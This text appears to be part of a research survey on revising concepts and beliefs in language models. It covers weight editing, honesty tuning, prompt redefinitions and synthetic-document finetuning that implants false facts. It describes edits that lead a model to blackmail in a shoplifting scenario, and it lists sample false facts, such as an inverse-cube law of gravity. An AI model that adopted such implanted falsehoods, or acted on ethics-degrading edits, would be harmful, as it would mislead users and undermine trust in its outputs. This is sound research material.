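The fine-tuned model could state the new definition but kept classifying instances by the old one. When it wrote definitions freely, 366 of the 452 were closer to the new meaning and 71 to the old, but its classification of instances changed only 0.7% of the time. ROME and MEMIT did better but still left about two thirds of the classifications unchanged. The highest rate of change for any model and method was 35.6%, and no method exceeded 17% on Mistral 7B.

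Part of the gap may arise because the question doesn't specify which meaning to use. A person who has just read that "military person" means a jockey might still call General Wheeler a military person. The low score for the prompt method fits this explanation. Developers would still have a problem, because they want the new meaning to apply without a reminder.

Another explanation is that the model never used a definition to classify Wheeler. It may have learned that he was a soldier from sentences about him, and that association would survive any change to the words that follow "The definition of military person is". Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they traced the concept "publisher" through LLaMA-2. The link between a particular publisher and the concept depended heavily on attention in the early layers, whereas ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward modules.

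Instance Change also rises when old members leave the category, even if no jockeys join it, so an edit that only made the model worse at recognising soldiers would score well too.

That flaw complicates a later result. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make successive ConceptEdit changes to LLaMA-2 7B without restoring the model in between. Instance Change was 25% after 20 edits, 10% after 100 and −9% after 200, so after 200 edits the model accepted more instances than it had before any. It could also reproduce only 10% of the new definitions, and its scores on tests of reasoning and question answering had fallen to zero. It performed better after the same number of edits to facts.

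Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the matrix's condition number, the ratio of the most to the least it can stretch a vector. This ratio grows with each edit, so later edits disturb more of what the matrix stores. Their remedy, PRUNE, shrinks the largest components of the accumulated updates. With PRUNE, the model still functioned after 200 edits and Instance Change was 32%. But it reproduced only 36% of the new definitions, so some of the changed verdicts may reflect confusion about the old categories more than use of the new ones.

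Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, avoid the growing ratio. ROME adds an update to $W$, but they multiply $W$ by a matrix that rotates vectors without changing their lengths. This improved performance over many edits by 12% compared with earlier methods and kept about 96% of the models' general abilities. The method is useful for someone making hundreds of edits, but it doesn't address the problem of a developer revising one concept, whose first edit doesn't carry over to the cases the concept covers.

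*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to move items from one category to another by changing the model's activations as it ran, without changing its weights. At every layer, the researchers subtracted a vector for the old category from the item's activation and added one for the new category. On Llama 3.1 8B, this produced the intended label in 1,400 of the 4,035 cases where the label should have changed, or 35%. So an item can keep its old category even when the edit is applied directly to that item.

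### Editing moral verdicts and conduct

ConceptEdit covers concrete categories such as publishers and skyscrapers, and Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude abstract ones such as rules and emotions. The closest work on morality is *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), in which Huang, Tan and colleagues edited the ethical behaviour of language models. They put ethical choices into the form that ROME uses for facts. In some edits, the subject is a situation and the new "fact" is what the model does in it. After such an edit, a model playing a security guard who sees someone shoplifting might blackmail the thief instead of calling the authorities. In other edits, the subject is an action and the new "fact" is a moral judgement of it.

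Their benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday manners to hard dilemmas such as a request for euthanasia. They used ROME, fine-tuning restricted to part of the model, and an instruction in the prompt to push open models towards good or bad conduct. Both methods that changed weights were highly effective in either direction in the scenario they targeted, while the prompt was less consistent.

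The edits also affected scenarios they did not target. Huang and colleagues made a single edit and measured how often the model chose or endorsed the right action in the other scenarios. Harmful edits lowered this accuracy on everyday norms, clear moral choices and ambiguous dilemmas. Answers changed most on questions about justice and virtue and least on questions about duties. But Llama 3 8B's scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

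This is nearly the opposite of the ConceptEdit result, in which a new definition did not carry over even to the concept's own members. The contrast doesn't show that moral concepts are easier to revise, because the experiments measured different things, and nobody gave these models a new definition of right or wrong. A single edit towards blackmail may have made the model more willing to choose the bad option in general, or more inclined to give one kind of answer, and the fall in accuracy could come from either.

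For a developer who wants "dishonest" to cover misleading truths, an edit with broad effects has both benefits and risks. Changing how the model advises the man selling the crashed car might improve its advice to estate agents, but it might also change its answers about euthanasia.

### Tuning in a direction for honesty

If a single edit can shift behaviour generally, a developer might prefer to target the general tendency directly. Researchers have found that a model's activations often differ in a consistent direction between honest and dishonest behaviour. They can steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations as it generates text. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, trained the direction into the weights so that nobody has to add it each time.

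He began with factual statements such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy". He paired each one with a correct true-or-false label and an instruction to be honest, and also with an incorrect label and an instruction to be dishonest. He ran both versions through Llama-2-13b-chat and averaged the differences in activations to get a vector $v$. He then fine-tuned part of the model with a loss based on

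$$\frac{1-\cos(h, v)}{2}$$

where $h$ is the model's activation just before it answers and $\cos(h,v)$ measures how closely the two directions match. The expression is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they are opposite. A smaller, ordinary loss on the answer's tokens kept the output coherent.

This generalised better than fine-tuning on true answers alone. One test used 21 prompts that gave the model an incentive to lie, such as casting it as a travel agent on commission whose customer asks about complaints against a resort. GPT-4 judged the tuned model more honest than the original on 76% of the prompts and less honest on 10%. The tuned model also did somewhat better than a steered one, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on true answers alone produced no significant improvement.

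An earlier round of the experiments, with a simpler loss, gave some evidence that the change resists later steering. On questions about common misconceptions, the honesty-tuned model was harder to steer towards dishonesty than the original, while the model fine-tuned on true answers showed no such resistance. This was a favourable test, because the steering used much the same direction that the tuning had reinforced. In a later write-up, Ackerman left resistance to steering and to malicious prompts for future work, and reported that the tuned models seemed more sensitive than the original to small changes in wording.

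Tuning of this kind changes how strongly a model leans towards honesty more than it changes what the model counts as honest. The vector comes from the contrast between true and false answers, which follows the old definition of honesty. That contrast doesn't cover a seller's remark that is true but misleading. Ackerman mentions the tuned model's "compulsive earnestness" in situations that call for white lies, which shows that the tendency grew stronger but the line between permitted and forbidden statements didn't change. A developer could instead build the vector from pairs of misleading and candid truths. That would be closer to the new concept, but the result would still depend on whether the model's activations separate those pairs cleanly.

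### A new word with no history

All these methods have to compete with what the model already associates with a word. Neologism learning avoids the contest by adding a word to the model's vocabulary. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up before doing anything else. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add one new embedding, freeze every other weight and train only the new numbers:

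$$\min_{E_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y^{(c)}, y^{(r)})\right]$$

$E_c$ is the embedding of the new word $c$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. Each request $x$ ends with a phrase such as "Give me a $c$ answer" and is paired with an answer $y^{(c)}$ that shows the intended concept and a default answer $y^{(r)}$ that doesn't. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as $y^{(c)}$ becomes more likely relative to $y^{(r)}$.

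Hewitt and colleagues taught seven such words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, using 2,100 examples for each. The words meant things like "short", "flattering" and "deliberately wrong". On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. Most closed nearly all of it, but the word for long answers closed only 36%.

The model could also describe some of the words, although its training included no descriptions. It explained the word for wrong answers as "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new words with longer summaries of the model's own descriptions, the summaries closed 83% of the gap. Although a new word starts with no meaning, training can give it associations that no person would expect. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer, and asking it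 for "a lack answer" shortened its replies from 43 sentences to 16 on average.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with LoRA fine-tuning on Mistral 7B. A word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and a word for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69.2%. Each word required training 4,096 numbers, against 3.4 million for LoRA. Fine-tuning did worse on both tasks, but the researchers hadn't tuned its settings, and the fine-tuned models often repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. A plain instruction in the prompt did about as well as the first word and better than the second, closing 85.7% of the gap. With both words in one request, the child-friendly score fell to 23.4%.

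Suppose a developer trained a new word, "blick", on answers that mislead with true statements. The word would have no old meaning to override, and the model would behave exactly as before whenever the word was absent, which is a stronger guarantee than any of the weight edits offers.

The main drawback of this guarantee is that nothing about "dishonest" has changed, so if the buyer asks whether the seller was being dishonest, the model will answer with the old concept. The developer could write "never give a blick answer" into the system prompt, but would then depend on the model following an instruction. Park and colleagues' results suggest that a plain description might work just as well. Hewitt and colleagues also prevented their model from writing the new words, so it could follow an instruction that used "blick" but couldn't call anyone's answer blick.

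Both studies taught styles of answering, which are easier to demonstrate than a rule for classifying other people's conduct. Teaching a model a word for true but misleading statements would require examples in which it judges sellers as well as examples in which it speaks on their behalf. The word would still lack the associations that make "dishonest" worth keeping.

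## Does a model follow a definition stated in its prompt?

The simplest way to revise a concept is to put a one-sentence definition in the prompt, where the developer can change it at any time. But this leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps the associations it learned for the word in pretraining and has to override them. In the ConceptEdit test, a new definition in the prompt changed under 4% of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's classifications. Later results are more encouraging, but most concern symbols, ordinary words and category labels, and the closest any of them come to a moral concept is hate speech.

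### Redefining π

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of the 11 winning entries, Redefine, has 1,244 items. A typical prompt says "Redefine π as 462" and asks for the first digit of π, and the model chooses between 4 and 3. In every item, the stated meaning gives one answer and the usual meaning gives the other, so the model's choice shows which meaning it used. Paid workers who checked a sample of the items agreed with the intended answer every time.

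In every series of models, the largest scored lower than the smallest. All of the smallest models beat the 50% that guessing would give, but more than half of the largest did not. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn stronger associations in pretraining and so rely less on the prompt. But most of these models were not trained to follow instructions. "Redefine π as 462" is an unusual sentence in ordinary text, and a model trained only to continue text may still give 3 the highest probability after a question about π.

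The same thing happened with code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes prompts that swapped the names of two built-in Python functions, so that a correct program had to call `print` to measure a length and `len` to print it. Large models preferred the usual code, which was now wrong. In *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues gave new values to physical constants and units of measure, and again found that larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompting strategy or the answer format made some difference, but models still fell back on memorised values.

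The strongest models have now largely solved the original task. Wu and Xiao (2026) reran all 1,244 Redefine items on newer models in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, which mainly studies what happens when a document's definition isn't in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of the items, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%.

Wu and Xiao also ran the items without the redefinition, and both GPT models then used the usual meaning about 98% of the time. A model that had never learned the usual meaning could also get the redefined items right, but the GPT models had learned it and still followed the prompt's definition. DeepSeek's result shows that a recent model can still be bad at following a redefinition, since guessing between two answers would score 50%.

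The items have been public since 2023, so the newer models may have trained on them. They are also about as easy as a redefinition can be, because the new meaning is explicit, the question comes straight after it, and nothing else in the prompt supports the old meaning. Replacing the value of π is simpler than widening the meaning of "dishonest", which requires the model to judge whether a true statement was meant to mislead.

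### Examples with flipped labels

A prompt can also convey a new meaning through examples. In a flipped-label experiment, researchers show the model texts with every label reversed, such as favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and hostile ones labelled "positive", and then give it a new text to label. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, with 16 examples of each label, on tasks that included sentiment and hate speech.

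They flipped only the examples and marked the model's answers against the ordinary labels, so a low score means that the model followed the prompt. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy. A model that the examples merely confuse should score about 50%. To score far below 50%, the model has to recognise a favourable review fairly reliably and then call it negative, which is why accuracy below chance shows that it has overridden the old meaning. If a model's usual accuracy is $a$, and it follows the flipped labels in a share $q$ of cases, its measured accuracy is

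$$(1-q)\,a + q\,(1-a)$$

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. By this formula, it followed the flipped labels about 84% of the time. If it had always followed them, its accuracy would have been 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, which is hard to interpret because a model that follows the flipped labels half the time ($q = 1/2$) and a model that guesses would both score 50%.

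Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override old meanings emerges with scale, which seems to contradict the Redefine results. Both studies tested Google's PaLM. Its largest version did no better than guessing on Redefine, but PaLM's accuracy with flipped labels fell as low as 31%, so it could override an old meaning in some conditions. The difference is most likely due to the amount of evidence in the prompt. Redefine gives one sentence, while the flipped-label prompts gave 32 examples, all consistent with the new meaning.

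Fine-tuning PaLM on tasks phrased as instructions made it worse at following flipped labels. The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, never scored below chance against the original labels, even when every label in the prompt was flipped. During this fine-tuning, labels keep their ordinary meanings and the instruction already describes the task, so a model can do well without relying much on the examples.

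Symbol tuning helps with this. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models on 22 labelled datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar", drawn from a set of about 30,000, so the models could work out the task only from the examples in the prompt. Although the training data contained no flipped labels, the tuning improved the models' ability to follow them by 26.5 percentage points in the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 in the one with 62 billion and 34.0 in the one with 540 billion.

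Wei, Hou and colleagues flipped the labels of the test items as well as the examples, so a high score here means that the model followed the prompt. The instruction-tuned models started far below 50%, and symbol tuning raised their scores only to around chance on average. It also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary tasks with meaningful labels by 6 to 7 points. Still, the experiment shows that the weight a model gives to its prompt depends partly on training, and that a developer can change that weight without teaching the model any particular definition.

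### An override rate that could only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that small models cannot flip their labels. The study covered eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and eight classification tasks, with up to eight examples in the prompt. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero for every model and task.

It could not have been anything else. The study defines the rate as the probability that the model's answer $f(x)$ matches both the true label $y^*(x)$ and the flipped label $\phi(y^*(x))$:

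$$P\left[f(x)=y^*(x)\ \text{and}\ f(x)=\phi(y^*(x))\right]$$

Flipping always changes the label, so no answer can match both the original and the flipped label. A model would score zero whether it followed the flipped examples perfectly or ignored them. The introduction instead describes the measure as counting predictions that are correct under the flipped labels, which would have been informative. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the flipped label 52.6% of the time.

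The accuracy figures tell a different story from the override rate. These are some of them for the same reviews, in percent, marked against the ordinary labels:

| Model | Ordinary labels, 8 examples | Flipped, 1 | Flipped, 2 | Flipped, 4 | Flipped, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
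| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

With eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama scored well below 50%, which by the formula above means it followed the flipped labels in roughly two thirds of cases. Mistral's score fell to 37.0% on a second set of reviews. Most of the models' scores were still falling when the study stopped adding examples, at a quarter of the number that Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues used. So small models can partly override the meaning of a label, but the study used too few examples to show the full extent. Gemma 3 4B, however, kept to the usual meanings. The instruction-tuned Llama followed the flipped labels less than the base version did, as with PaLM.

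Krishna Kumar's prompts also opened with an instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, but didn't include any notice that the words had changed meaning. The examples contradicted the instruction as read in ordinary English, so following the instruction over the examples isn't obviously a mistake.

Swapping two labels is an unusual revision because it changes the verdict on every item but keeps the same items grouped together. A model can therefore follow the swap by working out its usual answer and giving the other one. The wider notion of dishonesty changes the verdict only on statements that are true but misleading, so a model that reversed its usual answers would get plain lies wrong.

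### Definitions written for annotators

Professional annotators usually label text using written guidelines that define each category, and a model can be given the same guidelines. In *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2023) tested whether models follow them. The models sorted sentences from chemistry papers into categories such as "background" and "conclusion", and sentences from company reports by the kind of capital described. Some prompts paired each label with its proper definition. Others moved definitions to the wrong labels, or replaced the labels with invented words such as "Snizzlewump".

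Models consistently did better when the prompt gave correct definitions than when it only listed the labels. When the definitions were paired with the wrong labels, only models with at least 70 billion parameters followed them, and only to a limited extent. Despite being larger, Falcon-180B did worse than Llama-2-70B in most conditions.

People also disagree about how to apply written definitions. Fonseca and Cohen hired three annotators for the company reports, trained each one individually and gave them guidelines with examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between each pair ranged from 0.27 to 0.35 in the first round. After individual feedback and better instructions, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.60. So when a model departs from a definition, the definition may be part of the reason.

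Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) come closer to moral concepts in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* One of their four datasets contains social media posts that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Another contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers attached the definitions to the wrong labels in every possible way and averaged the results, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With the wrong definitions, GPT-4's score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech and from 0.83 to 0.74 on the sentence pairs. The three smaller models' scores mostly fell too, by varying amounts.

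Mohammadi and colleagues interpret these results in two incompatible ways. In discussing the swapped definitions, they conclude that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. In their abstract, they conclude that models often default to what they learned in training. The scores fit the second interpretation better, assuming that they marked answers against the original labels, as their treatment of the fall implies. Three definitions can be attached to three labels in five wrong ways. Three of these leave one label correct, and a perfect classifier that followed the definitions would score 0. The other two leave none correct, and it would score −0.5. A model that fully followed the definitions should therefore average −0.2 across the five. GPT-4 stayed at 0.74 on the sentence pairs, which means that it mostly went by the names of the labels.

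A correct definition barely improved GPT-4's score on hate speech, from 0.33 with no definition to 0.36 with one written by experts. In the paper's other experiments, GPT-4 scored 0.42 and 0.44 with correct definitions, so a difference of 0.03 is too small to mean much. When the researchers gave it flatly wrong definitions for the sentence pairs, GPT-4 often declined to answer because the definitions conflicted.

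These models are all several generations old, and the Redefine rerun suggests that newer ones would follow the definitions better. A harder problem is that both studies used definitions that were simply right or wrong for their labels. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately left out definitions on which experts reasonably disagree, because they couldn't have told whether a model was insensitive to such a definition or disagreed with it. A developer who revises "dishonest", "harm" or "toxic" is almost always choosing between disputed definitions. A model could find these easier to follow, since its training data will include people using the word in the new way, or harder, since the definitions are more alike and the model may not distinguish them.

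### Keeping to a definition

In all these tests, the model has to give a verdict right after the definitions or examples. In a real conversation, a user may write several paragraphs before asking for one, and use the word in its old sense throughout. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested a very small version of this, with a single sentence between the redefinition and the question.

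They took 30 common words and formed all 870 ordered pairs. For each pair, they told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, to interpret one word as the other. They then gave it an unfinished sentence and recorded the probability of each of the two words coming next. In their running example, the model is told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then given "The cat chased the tiny gray" to complete. Without the instruction, the average probability was 18% for the natural word ("mouse" in the example) and 0% for the other ("letter"). With the instruction, the natural word fell to 2% and the instructed word rose to 59%. So the model applied the redefinition when the unfinished sentence came right after it.

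Next they inserted one sentence before the question, without any comment on what it was for. There were four conditions, shown here with the same instruction and question (the sentences about the post are made up to match their design):

| Condition | Inserted sentence | Effect on the instructed word, "letter" |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "The letter eats crumbs." | Remains preferred, with little change |
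| Contradicting | "The mouse came in the post." | Loses to "mouse" |
| Competing | "The mouse eats crumbs." | Loses to "mouse" |
| Compatible | "The letter came in the post." | Becomes less likely, but "mouse" doesn't overtake it |

The reinforcing sentence uses "letter" for the animal, as the instruction does. The contradicting sentence reverses this, using "mouse" for something that arrives by post. The competing sentence is ordinary English that calls the animal a mouse, which is evidence against calling it a letter. The compatible sentence uses "letter" in its old sense. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that this dilutes the new meaning without replacing it, because a word can have two senses.

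Using the redefined word in its old sense only weakened the redefinition; the reversals came from sentences containing the other word. Without an instruction, the same sentences had little effect, so the model wasn't just learning a new meaning from each one. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that it treats a redefinition as evidence, which later text can revise. In a smaller test on 56 pairs, the pattern remained when the instruction covered "the rest of this conversation".

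A simpler explanation for much of this is that the model may have favoured whichever of "mouse" and "letter" it had read last, once the instruction had made both plausible. Both sentences that caused a reversal contain "mouse", and the two that caused no reversal contain "letter". Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that words tend to become more likely after appearing in a prompt, and that their experiment can't separate this from a change in meaning. This could account for the two reversals, but recency alone would not explain why the compatible sentence made "letter" less likely.

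The test also measures which word the model writes, while the instruction was about how to read words. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid writing "mouse", so a model that returns to writing "mouse" isn't necessarily violating it. One alternative wording in the 56-pair test told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, and the results followed much the same pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of a redefinition is fragile in this model, but it doesn't show that the model failed to retain the new meaning.

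For the developer with the wider definition of dishonesty, much of the later text would be harmless. For example, a user who calls a plain lie dishonest is consistent with both definitions. The risk comes from a user who writes that the seller "wasn't dishonest, because every word was true", or who describes the seller's misleading remark as good salesmanship. The first case is a bit like the compatible condition and the second like the competing one, though swapping nouns is very different from arguing about a moral concept.

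GPT-6 Astra may not abandon a stated definition as easily as a much weaker model answering without any written reasoning. But its 99.8% on Redefine is not evidence that it would keep following the definition, since those prompts have nothing between the definition and the question. General ability may not predict this well either. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller, which found that repeated contrary examples in a prompt can lead a model to depart from an explicit instruction, and that standard capability tests do not predict well which models will do so.

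## Does a trained revision survive new wording, new tasks and argument?

A definition in the prompt competes with everything else in the prompt. Training puts the revision into the weights, where a user's later remarks can't erase it but may still outweigh it. Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how well such revisions last, using false facts rather than moral concepts. They measured "belief depth", or how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They looked for generality (the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it), robustness (the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny and argument) and internal representations that resemble those of true statements.

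### Twenty-four false facts

They chose 24 facts and grouped them by initial plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends.

| Class | Facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
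| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | News in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |

The facts from after the training cutoff are the weakest test of whether fine-tuning can override an old belief. Slocum and colleagues started from surprising real events, and in the false version the event never happened. The unedited model often assigned a high probability to that version too.

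They tried three ways of implanting each fact in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they kept the one that worked best. For model editing, they used AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that limits its changes to directions that should leave other knowledge alone. For SDF, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact.

AlphaEdit did badly on nearly everything, but the task didn't suit it. It needs each claim as a subject with an old answer and a new one, which works for a country's capital but not for a story with several connected parts. When Slocum and colleagues cut the claims down to fit, the model couldn't link them together. When they left more context in, the edit became tied to that context as well as to the subject. The result is still relevant to concepts, because a new definition of dishonesty is more like a story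 with connected parts than a single fact.

### Using the fact without a reminder

One model had learned the false fact that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. To test whether it would apply this fact in different tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

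Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, though less well on egregious facts. SDF could also change answers on distantly related topics. The model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another model was trained on the false claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at certain mathematical ratios. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, it cited invented brain scans of traders as a source of demand and arrived at $66 million. The AlphaEdit model, which didn't use the claim, estimated about $23 million. These are single answers, so the difference in dollars means little, but the SDF model did use the invented research in its reasoning.

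Changes in wording had little effect. The SDF models gave the false answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, the only language used in the synthetic documents. Adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question also made no difference.

The prompted models did about as well as the SDF models on all of these tests, so a developer who looked only at these results would have no reason to pay for training.

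### Scrutiny and argument

When Slocum and colleagues challenged the models' false beliefs, the SDF models kept them better than the prompted models did. In one test, the system prompt began, "You were just finetuned on something false," and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief fell only slightly in the SDF models but a lot in the prompted models. For example, the SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

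In another test, the model read a passage based on the false fact and had to find what was wrong with it. The SDF model trained on the Kansas story objected to a minor detail about a six-week abortion ban but repeated that the amendment had passed. SDF models usually missed the falsehood unless the fact was among the least plausible. They found it somewhat more often when told that another model had written the passage.

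Slocum and colleagues also had Claude argue against each belief over four turns. The SDF models mostly kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it, whereas the prompted models often gave it up. Claude's arguments were not always good. In the Kansas debate, it kept objecting that a 52% to 48% vote was too close to change the law so quickly, but a simple majority is enough to amend the Kansas constitution. A user might have done better by arguing that Kansas would have had different laws ever since if the vote had gone that way. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out facts about the world that conflicted with an implanted belief, the SDF models usually kept the belief, often by appealing vaguely to nuance. Contrary documents in the context had much more effect than argument.

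The egregious facts were the main exception. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, where doubling the distance between two bodies divided the force between them by eight instead of the correct four. But when asked to critique a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it identified the law as false. The training had made the false law the default for solving problems, but the model still knew the real one and used it when asked to look for errors. A developer who tested only the physics problems would have thought the revision was complete.

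Training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents also works less well for egregious facts. One such fact was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. Belief in it was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, and 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times. Stating an egregious fact in the system prompt as well as training on it weakened belief, perhaps because the statement led the model to scrutinize the fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that whether a belief trained with SDF holds across contexts probably depends mostly on its content, and that researchers need to check each one.

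*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to believe whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. The model learned from synthetic documents, each paired with the fact it assumed, so that a developer could later insert new facts without retraining. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the belief when someone pushed back over several turns. Models trained by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on 10,000 documents about a single fact resisted this pressure better.

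### More time to think

If a false belief survives only because the model answers quickly, more reasoning should weaken it. Slocum and colleagues tested this with six of the facts on Qwen3-32B, which can reason in writing before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps of reasoning or for deeper analysis, told the model to think for as long as a working day, or forced it to write a set number of tokens. In every case they also told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew.

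None of this consistently reduced belief. The model changed sides while reasoning no more than 10% of the time. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the false fact was egregious and towards the falsehood if it was plausible. With the cake fact, it noted that 350°F was common advice but settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason doesn't reward it for questioning its firm beliefs. They stopped at 1,200 tokens, less than a thousand words, because Qwen only repeated itself beyond that. A model that can reason productively for much longer might do better.

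Across models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with size. Belief was also unaffected when Slocum and colleagues first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining synthetic document finetuning (SDF). But all these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Belief or role-play?

A model that had learned to play the part of someone who believes a fact could pass many of these tests. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current measures can't distinguish this role-play from belief. It suggests that harmful beliefs would make a slightly better test, because a model might refuse to act them out.

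Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when told to examine its own reasoning. On subtle facts and those from before the cutoff, it also dropped the false answer much more often than the SDF model did in scenarios where that answer would cause real harm. Simple pretence is therefore an unlikely explanation for the SDF model's answers on those facts. The SDF model could still be playing a role that it learned in training, without being asked to.

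In a related experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed this prompt after training, the model did not hold the false belief. It had learned to give the false answers only when told to pretend. A developer who fine-tunes a model with "for this exercise, treat misleading truths as dishonest" in every prompt might likewise find that the new definition disappears with the prompt. Deliberative alignment avoids this problem by deleting the policy from the prompts before fine-tuning. The instruction to pretend probably mattered too, since warnings that a document was false had little effect on belief in plausible facts.

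### What the activations show

Slocum and colleagues also looked for belief inside the model. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Given the activation $h$ at the end of a statement, it estimates the probability that the model represents the statement as true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets the numbers $w$ and $b$. They trained it on 200 true and false statements about ordinary things, such as whether a named airline is a company, and then applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts, after either SDF or prompting, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The egregious facts were again the main exception.

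The SDF models' high probe scores are weaker evidence of deep belief than they seem, because the prompted models also scored high and then gave up their beliefs under pressure. When Slocum and colleagues ran the probe with the system prompt that urged scrutiny, the prompted models' scores fell more than the SDF models' did.

They therefore tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true facts and 20 facts that were not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. They included implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents. The probe caught most of the false facts, but missed all of those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. No single direction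 in the activations reliably separated these missed facts from real knowledge.

The probe may flag a fact that the model believes. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe relied on features for false claims and hypothetical situations, but also on one that responded to how normal something seemed. Their synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have been detecting that style.

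### Earlier conversation can bring back the old answer

Slocum and colleagues challenged their models openly, but an edit can also fail when nobody disputes it. Suppose a developer edits a model to answer that Tim Cook works for Amazon. A user asks who is in charge of developing the iPhone, then asks where Tim Cook works, and the model answers Apple again. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, CHED, to measure this effect.

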